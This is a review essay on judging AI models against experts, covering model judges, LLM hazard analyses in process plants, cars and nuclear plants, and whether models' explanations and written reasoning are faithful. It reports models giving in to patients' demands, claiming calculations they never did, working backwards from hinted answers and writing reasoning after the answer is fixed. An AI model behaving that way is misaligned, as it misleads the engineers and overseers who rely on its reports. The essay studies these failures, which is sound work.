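A model can recommend the right action for reasons that no specialist would accept. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an explanation relies on the features that experts use. It draws on the judgement of ten specialists and covers seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology. For each task, a model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria, which the specialists corrected until they agreed on it. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that people over 65 are at higher risk.

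To score an explanation, GPT-5-mini splits it into single claims, discards any that are irrelevant or that the patient's data don't support, and groups the rest by criterion. Each group gets 1 if it fully matches the criterion, 0.5 if it partly matches and 0 if it doesn't. For example, "The patient is at risk as they are 72" gets 1, while the same claim about a 64-year-old may get 0.5. Each claim gets the highest score among its groups, discarded claims get 0, and the final score is the average over all claims.

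If an explanation contains three claims that score 1, 0.5 and 0, its average is 0.5. If the model had written only the first claim, the explanation would have scored 1. The average therefore penalises irrelevant reasons but not missing ones, so a model could do well by mentioning the patient's age and ignoring their temperature. The method also doesn't test whether the model used the reasons it gave.

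*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) counts what an answer leaves out. It has 11 tasks, such as summarising a legal case or writing a clinical note, each with a rubric that experts wrote or checked. A legal summary, for instance, has to identify the cause of action, the law it rests on and the remedy sought. One model extracts what the answer contains on each point, and another compares it with what a reference answer contains. *Precision* is the share of points on which the reference supports the answer, *recall* is the share on which the answer covers the reference, and F1 combines the two.

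The best of 11 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 of only 26.8 percent. Yet models wrote something on more than 67 percent of the points that the rubrics required. They often covered the topics an expert would cover but got the content wrong, which is very close to plausible narration. Such an answer would still pass a rubric that only requires it to "discuss ventilation".

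### Using a model as the marker

Specialists can't read every answer each time a new model comes out, so researchers usually have a *model judge* apply the experts' rubric. To check the judge, they have it and several people mark the same sample, then compare how closely the judge agrees with the people and how closely the people agree with one another. Wu and colleagues did this with 1,410 labels from three physicians. The average weighted kappa was 0.804 between their judge and the physicians, and 0.784 among the physicians.

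High overall agreement can hide disagreement on a particular label. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), three model judges voted on whether chatbots had given in to patients' demands in simulated emergency visits. Their kappas with two clinicians were 0.957 and 0.936, close to perfect agreement. But the clinicians labelled 5.3 and 10.5 percent of the 95 conversations as avoiding the issue, a label the judges never used. A company should therefore check agreement on each label, especially rare and dangerous ones.

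A model used as a judge also has to be compared with people. Ruan and colleagues supported their choice of GPT-4o as judge by showing that it agreed with Gemini 2.0 Flash, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement with the experts who wrote the rubrics.

Model judges have several known biases. They may prefer longer answers, answers in their own style, and, when comparing two, whichever comes first. The remedies are to penalise length, use judges from different companies, and run each comparison in both orders. Wu and colleagues tried the first two. The length penalty barely changed the rankings, and judges from Anthropic and Google still rated OpenAI's models highest. A bias towards correct conclusions is harder to remove. Models in the study of damaged maths solutions often approved bad reasoning because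 the final answer was right, so a judge should mark the reason separately, preferably without seeing the conclusion.

Some researchers have replaced the panel with models. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, six models acted as the experts for a script concordance test. That may be adequate for a classroom exercise, but if the test were used on other models, those that shared the panel's mistakes would score higher. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Dünki and colleagues) found that models endorsed proposals too readily and couldn't reliably separate those that surgeons agreed on from those they disputed.

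Agreement among models is not a substitute for expert judgement either. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* revisited a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views in between. The 24 experts reached agreement on 141 of 180 questions. When Llama 3 was prompted five times at its least random setting, its answers agreed on all 180.

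### When the experts are the problem

Experts should give a reason with every rating, because the right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If they read the question differently, the test writer should reword it. If they disagree about a fact that can be measured, someone should measure it. If they differ over how much risk to accept, the test should preserve their different answers. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, models matched a breast-cancer panel's first choice on 54 to 64 percent of questions, and 77 to 89 percent when the top two choices counted. Accepting only the most popular answer would have marked many defensible choices as errors.

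Errors that all the experts share, such as a mistaken belief about infrared meters among gas testers, are more dangerous because they don't lower kappa. The panel should therefore include someone from outside the trade, such as an engineer from the meter's manufacturer, and the test should include accidents in which the accepted practice turned out to be wrong. An answer that every expert rejects is worth re-examining if its reasoning can be checked by experiment.

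Experts also mistake local habits for general rules. Wu and colleagues assigned cases to specialists from different institutions, who adjusted the recommendations or added missing details in 61 percent of cases, partly to remove one hospital's habits. Most of the raters still came from academic hospitals. A safety panel should draw on several sites, and its members should label each requirement as physical, legal or specific to one site, so that a model doesn't lose marks for breaking site rules it hasn't been given.

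Specialists may be less swayed by style than lay readers, but smooth text misled annotators in the How2Everything pilot studies. It helps to write the rubric before seeing any answers and to put all the answers into the same plain format. The test writer can also mix in a few polished answers that give a false mechanism and a few clumsy answers that give the right one. If a rater prefers the polished ones, someone else should check the rest of that rater's marks.

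## What do safety engineers find when they check a model's hazard analysis?

Experts can also judge a model's *hazard analysis*, the structured search for what could go wrong in a system. This is a demanding test because the analyst starts with only a description of the system and has to think of the failures, trace each one from cause to consequences, and decide which safeguards would stop it. The answers also have to be specific to the system. "High pressure could cause a leak" is true of almost any vessel, but an engineer needs to know which valve could raise the pressure, which vessel would fail first, and whether the relief valve is large enough.

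### A worksheet that resembles the expert's

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same prompt and the same drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments. Each model filled in worksheets for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the researchers compared with a worksheet that experts had prepared.

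All four models scored above 86 percent for similarity to the expert worksheet. Yet only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid.

Both results can be true because a scenario can match the expert's almost word for word and still be wrong. Suppose an expert writes "Valve V-101 fails closed, so pressure rises in the tank upstream", and a model writes the same sentence with "downstream" at the end. Ten of the eleven words match, so a measure of shared words would give the model 91 percent. But a closed valve holds back the flow, so the pressure builds up before the valve. An engineer who trusted the model would put the relief valve on the wrong tank. HAZOP worksheets also repeat the same guidewords and stock phrases on every page, which makes any two of them look alike.

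Some of the invalid scenarios may come from misreading the drawing rather than from bad reasoning about the plant. A tester could check this by giving the model a written list of the connections along with the drawing. Whatever the cause, the engineer checking the worksheet has to find and discard the invalid scenarios. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the study, only about 13 of those would be valid, leaving 21 to discard.

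The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. A procedural safeguard, such as "operators must monitor the level", works only if somebody takes the correct action in time. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), safety there depended on correct and timely action by operators who had inadequate procedures and a control board that gave inaccurate information. Procedural safeguards are also the easiest to write without understanding the plant, because "follow the operating procedure" can be written for any hazard. To propose an automatic shutdown, the model has to know what the shutdown should measure and which valve it should close.

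### Rating the danger of a car that accelerates by itself

Lee and colleagues tested four models that are now old. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry and used 1,000 of them to test nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Every case involves the same fault, in which the car produces drive force the driver didn't ask for, but the road, weather, speeds and other traffic vary. The model has to describe what could happen and who is at risk, then rate the danger on three scales from the car-safety standard ISO 26262.

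| Rating | What it measures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | How badly people could be hurt | S0, no injuries | S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure (E) | How likely the car is to be in this situation | E0, almost never | E4, high probability |
| Controllability (C) | Whether the driver or others could avoid the harm | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult or impossible to control |

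The three ratings determine the *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), which sets how strict the safety requirements must be. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D (the strictest), 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A total of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, means the hazard needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

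With three worked examples in the prompt, the models scored between 0.956 and 0.999 out of 1 on identifying who was at risk. But the scenario already names the other road users, so this part requires little reasoning. On the chain of events from the fault to the accident, the best score was 0.200, or about 1.8 on the grader's scale from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues describe the models as producing plausible hazard narratives, which is consistent with the average across the descriptive tasks. But GPT-5.4-mini, for one, averaged 0.598 only because its near-perfect score for people at risk offset its 0.197 for the chain of events.

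The ratings were worse. Wu and colleagues scored them with *macro-F1*, which averages the F1 scores of the individual levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. The best score for the integrity level was 0.261, from GPT-5.5.

The researchers also had the models write out their reasoning before answering. This made the models much more likely to make a dangerous error, choosing QM when the experts had assigned level A, B or C. The error rate rose from 14.9 to 41.0 percent across the three levels, and from 10.8 to 39.2 percent for level C, the highest in the collection.

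Overall accuracy would not have shown this change. When the models wrote out their reasoning, accuracy on the integrity level rose for at least six of the nine, and for Qwen3.5-122B it more than doubled, from 23.7 to 53.3 percent. QM is over-represented among the right answers, so a model can gain accuracy by choosing it more often, even if it dismisses more real hazards. Written reasoning did reduce errors for eight of the nine models on one numerical task, estimating how long the car can tolerate the fault before someone is in danger, but GPT-5.5 made larger errors.

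### Are the models wrong, or do they follow different conventions?

A low score could mean that the model doesn't understand the danger, or that it doesn't know how a particular group of companies rates it. One error that Wu and colleagues analysed shows how hard it can be to tell which. A car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour is slowing as it approaches a junction, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts chose C1, which in the standard means that at least 99 percent of people could avoid the harm. The model chose C3, meaning fewer than 90 percent could. Both chose S3 and E4, so the experts' total was 8 (level B) and the model's was 10 (level D).

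A rough calculation helps to judge the disagreement. If the car is travelling at speed v, the fault accelerates it at a, the driver reacts after time t and the brakes then slow it at b, the stopping distance is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

The speed v is 11.1 metres per second. If a is 2 and b is 7 metres per second squared, a driver who reacts in one second stops after about 24 metres, but one who takes a second and a half needs about 33, which is where the person is crossing. The experts could reasonably reply that the driver is already slowing down and probably has a foot on the brake, but the scenario doesn't state this. C3 may well be too pessimistic, but C1 isn't obviously right either. The model also erred on the safe side, since a rating that is too high wastes money but one that is too low can kill someone, and macro-F1 treats the two errors alike.

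Exposure depends even more on convention. Driving on a wet city street is common, but doing so at dusk with a cyclist 33 metres ahead is rare. The rating therefore depends on how finely a company divides up situations, and a model can't work that out from physics.

The descriptions have a similar problem. In another of the study's examples, the expert describes the car as travelling downhill, and Wu and colleagues fault the model for leaving out context such as the road's characteristics. The scenario they give mentions a city street, the speeds and the distance to the car in front, but no slope, so the model couldn't have known about the hill. The model did make mistakes, because it left out the distance and described the road as straight without any basis. But if many expert descriptions contain details that are missing from the scenario, the scores of about 0.2 are too low.

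Two safety engineers reviewed each case separately and agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations. This suggests the annotations are consistent, but the engineers had trained on the same definitions and were reviewing existing analyses. Engineers at another company might have chosen different ratings.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple set of rules with no language model. The rules give the highest severity if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise base severity on the difference in speed. They give C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within the safe distance, and C0 otherwise. The table compares the rules' macro-F1 with the models' scores. Each rating has 18 model results, from nine models tested with and without written reasoning.

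| Rating | Simple rules | Best model | Model results that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 (GPT-5.5) | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 (GPT-5.5) | 13 of 18 |
| Integrity level | 0.171 | 0.261 (GPT-5.5) | 5 of 18 |

All nine models did worse than the rules on both severity and controllability when they wrote out their reasoning. A few facts about the scenario partly predict the severity labels, so those labels evidently aren't arbitrary. The evidence for controllability is weaker, because the rules' score of 0.145 is also poor. But the rules can't show whether the labels reflect understanding or convention, since either could produce a pattern.

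A useful next experiment would be to have engineers from other companies rate the same cases. If those engineers also scored about 0.26, the test would mostly be measuring familiarity with local practice. A second would be to give the models the companies' written rating rules and measure how much their scores improve.

The increase in wrong QM ratings is harder to attribute to convention, because the models and labels were the same both times and only the instruction to write out the reasoning changed. Whatever the right rating is for the car at the junction, a model that dismisses far more hazards when it writes out its reasoning is a poor choice for deciding which ones engineers can ignore.

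### Unsafe commands and unfinished analyses

Some accidents happen even though every component works as designed. Engineers use *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) to look for ways this could happen, treating the system as a set of controllers that give commands. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes it, they list the losses people want to avoid, then identify the hazards that could cause those losses and the *unsafe control actions* that could cause those hazards. Finally, they write rules to prevent those actions.

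A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. In a confined-space job, one unsafe control action is a supervisor ordering a worker into a tank that still contains nitrogen. Context is essential because the same order is safe once fresh air has replaced the nitrogen.

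Early chatbots struggled with the first steps of a hazard analysis. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT couldn't state any satellite hazards that met STPA's definition. A hazard in STPA is a dangerous state of the whole system, such as two satellites being too close together. When the user asked it to try again, ChatGPT listed component failures, such as a faulty onboard processor. It then explained that these answers followed the guideline by focusing on the state of the system, so it could describe the rule even while breaking it.

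*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers used ChatGPT to look for unsafe control actions in a car's automatic emergency brake and in a system for managing electricity demand, then compared its answers with published expert analyses. When they asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some new unsafe actions but missed some that the experts had identified. When they prompted it separately for each step, it found all the unsafe actions the experts had listed, plus others. It did best when experts also examined each answer and used their own knowledge to write the next question.

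Qi and colleagues found that experts using ChatGPT identified more than was listed in two published example analyses. This is narrower than their conclusion that a well-designed collaboration may outperform human experts. The published brake analysis lists only four unsafe actions for the braking command, and that list may not have been meant to be complete. The study also has no group of experts who spent the same extra time without ChatGPT, so the time could account for some of the improvement. Both published analyses may also have been in ChatGPT's training data.

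A prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per command, on average, than a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. A team might therefore prefer the general prompt if it wants more ideas, or the specific one if it has little time to check them.

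In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025), Kaya, Bovell and colleagues had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone on STPA and FRAM, a method that studies how normal variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and followed the requested format more closely, but both models failed to consider the system as a whole and didn't build on their earlier answers. This is consistent with the results of Qi and colleagues, whose least successful approach also left the model to work alone. Ignoring earlier answers is a serious fault in STPA because each stage depends on the one before. For example, a safety rule is useless if it doesn't address any of the hazards already listed.

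Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that enforces some of this structure by creating a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. Three controllers with four commands each and four types of unsafe action would produce 48 entries. The model can't skip a combination, but it can still fill an entry with nonsense or leave a controller off the list. The tool also makes the analysis less useful as a test of understanding, because the model doesn't have to work out which combinations to consider.

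### An analysis of nuclear operators

Nuclear engineers use *human reliability analysis* to estimate how likely operators are to make a mistake in an emergency. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write two scenarios in which a steam generator tube ruptures and radioactive water leaks from the reactor's cooling circuit into the steam system. The model then analysed the operators' tasks using IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two specialists in the method reviewed the result.

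The scenarios were coherent and technically detailed, although the researchers suspected some settings came from different plant designs. The analysis was much weaker. It left out required steps, including the account of how events unfold, the timeline and the breakdown of the operators' tasks. It also mixed in concepts from other methods and named the "dominant failure modes" before anyone had calculated which failures were likely.

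Some of these faults concern vocabulary. The specialists objected to "teamwork" where the method uses "interteam coordination", but a model could make that mistake and still understand the emergency. Other faults concern the reasoning. The model treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate tasks, each with its own chance of failure. The specialists wrote that analysts usually combine them because operators alternate between the two and "one affects the other". Treating linked tasks as independent can make the estimated chance of failure badly wrong. Naming the dominant failures before doing the calculation is worse, because nothing supports the conclusion.

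This was one analysis by one model from 2025, so it can't show how often such errors occur. A reviewer needs to know the method as well as the plant, because an engineer who knew only the plant would have recognised the emergency and found the details convincing, and might not have noticed that whole steps were missing.

### What happens to the engineer who checks the draft

In most of these studies, experts judged a model's work to evaluate the model. In ordinary use, an engineer would check a model's draft and then sign the final analysis, and the draft may affect what the engineer notices. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that a draft narrows the search for hazards in four ways. It suggests which kinds of hazard are relevant, leads the engineer to spend more time checking what is there and less time looking for what is missing, and makes the engineer doubt a hazard that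 the model didn't list. It also encourages managers to shorten the schedule, because the draft took only minutes.

Siddique turns this argument into a mathematical model. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85 percent of the hazards, and an AI system finds 65 percent. When the engineer reviews the AI's draft, each of the four effects reduces the chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed. Siddique multiplies that chance by 0.8 for the narrower view, 0.3 for the time spent checking, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for the shorter schedule:

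0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086

The engineer therefore finds only about 9 percent of the hazards that the AI missed. Together, the engineer and the AI find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68 of the hazards, which is less than the engineer would have found alone.

| Way of working | Hazards found, according to the model |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% |
| AI writes a draft and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
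| Engineer does the analysis and AI does the paperwork | 84% |
| Three engineers and AI work separately, then combine their results | 88% |
| Engineer does the analysis first, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique states that these values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The 0.3 for time spent checking accounts for most of the fall.

The comparison also has flaws. It uses three engineers for separate work but only one for reviewing a draft. With one engineer, the formula for separate work gives 84 percent, slightly less than the engineer finds alone. That can't be right, because adding the AI's list to the engineer's can't remove any hazards. The error occurs because this formula includes hazards that everyone overlooks, and the other formulas don't. Siddique also calculates that reviewing a draft would do no harm if the AI found at least 74 percent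 of the hazards, but the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 84 percent.

The evidence for the separate effects is better, though it comes from other kinds of work. Siddique cites research on automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on automated advice, and a field experiment with 758 consultants. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it did 19 percentage points worse than those who didn't. Safety engineers may be more suspicious than consultants, since their job is to look for faults, but they would also have many visible errors to correct. Siddique reports that Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote needed correction by an expert. An engineer who has corrected half of a long list may feel that the review was thorough without having looked for anything missing from the list.

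A company could test whether a draft hazard analysis narrows its engineers' search. It would take a system with well-known hazards, prepare a draft that leaves out ten of them, and give the draft to half of its engineers. The other half would start with a blank worksheet and have the same amount of time. If the first group found fewer of the ten missing hazards, the draft would have narrowed their search. Until someone does this, it is sensible for engineers to write their own list before seeing the model's. But they still have to do the full analysis, so the company loses most of the time it hoped to save.

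## Can a model's account of its own reasoning be trusted?

An engineer who doubts an entry in a model's hazard analysis can ask the model how it reached that entry. The reply can be good or bad in three ways. It is *correct* if it is true of the plant or the procedure, *faithful* if it is true of how the model reached its answer, and *predictive* if it helps a reader predict the model's answers in other cases.

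### Correct but not faithful

Adding on paper is a procedure with a reason for every step. To add 36 and 59, a person adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, answered 95 and described this method when asked how it got there.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the model had instead used two parallel routes. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable imitation made of 30 million *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced the answer. One route estimated the size of the sum, adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get about 92. The other looked up the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining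 the two gave 95, and neither carried a 1.

The explanation was correct but not faithful. Lindsey and colleagues think this happened because the model learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. It learned to explain them by imitating people's explanations, but it learned to do them through adjustments to its internal values that came with no explanation. Similarly, in the air test, a model might give the manual's reason for testing oxygen first when its answer came from having seen that order thousands of times.

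Other accounts are more accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language report on the same research, reports that Claude's internal activity matched its written steps on a problem that required the square root of 0.64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hinted answer. Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding a match, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

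### Predicting the next answer

Tracing a short prompt took a researcher hours in 2025, so it is not a practical way to check every explanation. Testing whether an explanation is predictive needs only more questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this property *counterfactual simulatability*. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answers to changed versions of the question. The score, which they call precision, is

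precision = correct predictions / cases in which the explanation allows a prediction

Suppose a model says that a catalytic meter's low flammable-gas reading is unreliable in a tank of nitrogen "because the sensor needs oxygen to burn the gas". The table gives four variations of this case with invented answers.

| Changed case | Reader's prediction | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon replaces the nitrogen | Unreliable | Unreliable | Correct |
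| The tank holds ordinary air | Reliable | Reliable | Correct |
| An infrared meter, which burns nothing, replaces the catalytic one | Reliable | Unreliable | Wrong |
| The meter is a month overdue for calibration | None, because the explanation doesn't cover it | Unreliable | Not counted |

The precision is 2/3. The explanation is correct, but it misleads the reader about what the model will output when the meter changes.

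A false explanation can also score perfectly. If the model had said that nitrogen damages the sensor and then called the reading reliable in argon, a reader would have predicted that answer from the explanation, but the answer would be dangerously wrong. A tester therefore has to check the answers against the expert standard as well as against the explanation.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested whether people could use GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations to predict the models' answers to related questions. On yes/no questions, the models' answers matched those predictions about 80 percent of the time. In one mismatch, GPT-4 said it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, then said it wasn't hard to find pork belly. How plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with how accurately it predicted the model's other answers.

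Precision has a weakness, which is that a reader can often guess the model's answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured how much the explanation added. If A₀ is the reader's accuracy without it and A₁ the accuracy with it, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A rise from 80 to 85 percent is a gain of 0.05/0.20, or 25 percent of the improvement that was possible.

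Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. The two cases in most pairs differed in one or two facts, such as a patient's age. Five other models read the tested model's explanation of its answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, by 11 to 37 percent. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

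Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some special knowledge of themselves, because a model's own explanations helped readers more than explanations from other developers' models that had given the same answer. The difference was small, with an average gain per developer of 30 to 36 percent from a model's own explanations and 28 to 33 percent from another model's. Another model has no access to what happened inside the first one, so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from having any sensible reason for the answer. Although this benefit is useful to readers, most of it isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful.

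The method works best when answers are short. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that nobody can predict the exact wording of a news summary from a model's explanation of how it writes one. A tester should therefore ask the model whether an air reading is reliable rather than ask it to describe the whole air test.

### Asking the model to change its own answer

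A model can also make the prediction itself. The tester asks the model to alter a case so that the model's answer would change, then gives it the altered case in a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tried this with seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all now old.

In one problem, someone puts jelly beans in a box until it weighs 2 pounds, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and then adds enough gummy worms to double the weight. The final weight is 16 pounds. The researchers asked a Llama model to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The model changed the first weight to 3 pounds, which gives (3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22. When it solved the revised problem, it answered 26.

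On school maths problems like this one, the models gave the intended answer to their altered case at most 13 percent of the time. When they altered film reviews to change the sentiment, most succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. The maths result is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because writing a problem with a chosen answer is hard and the models had to solve it without showing working. It is more worrying that one Mistral model's success on the maths problems rose from 0 to 86 percent when the original exchange was still visible, although the problems were no easier. The target number was in view, so the model may simply have repeated it. A tester who asks the follow-up question in the same conversation could easily mistake this for consistency.

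*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used simpler tasks and stronger models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one task, the models predicted from a person's age and education whether the person earned more than $50,000. When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models succeeded 97 percent of the time on average, but they found the smallest such change only 36 percent of the time. When they failed, it was usually because their change was too small to reverse the prediction.

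Extreme edits partly explain the high score. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest values available for floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors 46 percent of the time. Such edits reverse the answer but don't reveal the model's threshold. The equivalent in the air test would be saying that the gas reading becomes reliable in ordinary air. Asking how little oxygen would be enough is more informative. If the model's answer is 12 percent, but it rejects a reading taken at 12 percent oxygen in a new conversation, the tester has learned that its stated threshold isn't the one it uses.

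### Deciding before the reasoning ends

Several studies from 2026 suggest that much of the reasoning a model writes before giving its answer is produced after the answer is already fixed. As a record of how the model reached its answer, this text may therefore have less of an advantage over an explanation written afterwards than it appears to.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's written reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence that most increases the model's confidence in its answer. It usually came well before the end of the reasoning. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the text and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent, depending on the task. The models often went on to question and recheck their answers, but this had almost no effect on the result.

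A real check that finds no mistake would also leave the answer unchanged, so the researchers altered numbers in the text as a further test. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95 percent of the time when they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, and 61 percent of the time when they changed a fifth of those before it. This shows that the early reasoning mattered, though the comparison is somewhat uneven. When the later numbers were changed, the model could still read the intact early reasoning, but when the early numbers were changed, it had no later reasoning to correct them.

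The type of question also matters. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small programs called probes to read the final answer from the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often find the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started close to chance and improved as the reasoning went on. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a similar pattern in two small Qwen 2.5 models. On school maths problems that the models eventually got right, they had the answer after the first step less than 5 percent of the time.

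*The Detection–Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) reports that 52 to 88 percent of the written reasoning comes after the answer is "recoverable". To test this, Wang and Zhu restarted the model from a partial text eight times and checked how often it reached the right answer, which is a looser standard than requiring it to answer immediately. After a tenth of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B succeeded in at least six of the eight attempts on 70 percent of maths problems, but it was right on only 34 percent when made to answer immediately. On many problems the model evidently had not yet reached the answer but would usually do so if allowed to continue.

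If these results carry over to safety procedures, a model's stated reasoning for "test oxygen first" probably justifies an answer it already had, because the order is easy to recall. Its reasoning about the 20-foot hose is more likely to have produced the answer, because the model has to work out the timing. An early answer can still come with correct reasons, as when an experienced tester answers at once and explains afterwards. But a reader shouldn't treat a paragraph of rechecking as evidence that the model checked its answer.

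### What researchers can see inside a model

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its output. In the best cases, it can show that a model used a particular intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active as the model produced the answer "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

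The researchers' closest example to a professional procedure is medical. The model was told that a woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and it had to choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never named pre-eclampsia, but the model's internal features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a bile-duct or gallbladder problem. The model had also named pre-eclampsia in its written rationale, so its explanation was faithful on this point.

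The researchers chose this textbook case from their successes, and they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In another case, the model asked a man with possible heart failure about chest pain. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had weighed the two likely diagnoses or just picked an alarming symptom, which is the distinction a tester would most want to make.

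More recent work has found mechanisms that serve several tasks. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes one part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers, days of the week and months. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Changing the internal sum changed the month in the answer, although the researchers had to use signals many times stronger than normal. A shared mechanism is good evidence that the model hasn't memorised each answer separately. For the air test, the equivalent would be a single representation of "this sensor needs oxygen" that affected the model's answers about nitrogen, argon and unfamiliar meters. However, a procedure with several instruments and hazards is far more complex than adding 6 to 8.

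Reading a model's internal activity has also helped little in predicting its ordinary mistakes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and found its causes by editing the prompts. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 tries, even though the arithmetic was visible. The function's input names had misled it: when the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 tries.

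Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Opus did no better with three tools that read the model's internal activity than it did from the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. Lindsey and colleagues had altered internal activity, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't let Opus do so because that would have come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. They also found no sign that models have special knowledge of themselves. When a small model and a second model were both trained on data about the second model's behaviour, the small model predicted that behaviour just as well. This conflicts with Mayne and colleagues' finding that models had a small advantage in predicting their own behaviour, though the two studies used different models and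 tests.

### Does the mechanism matter?

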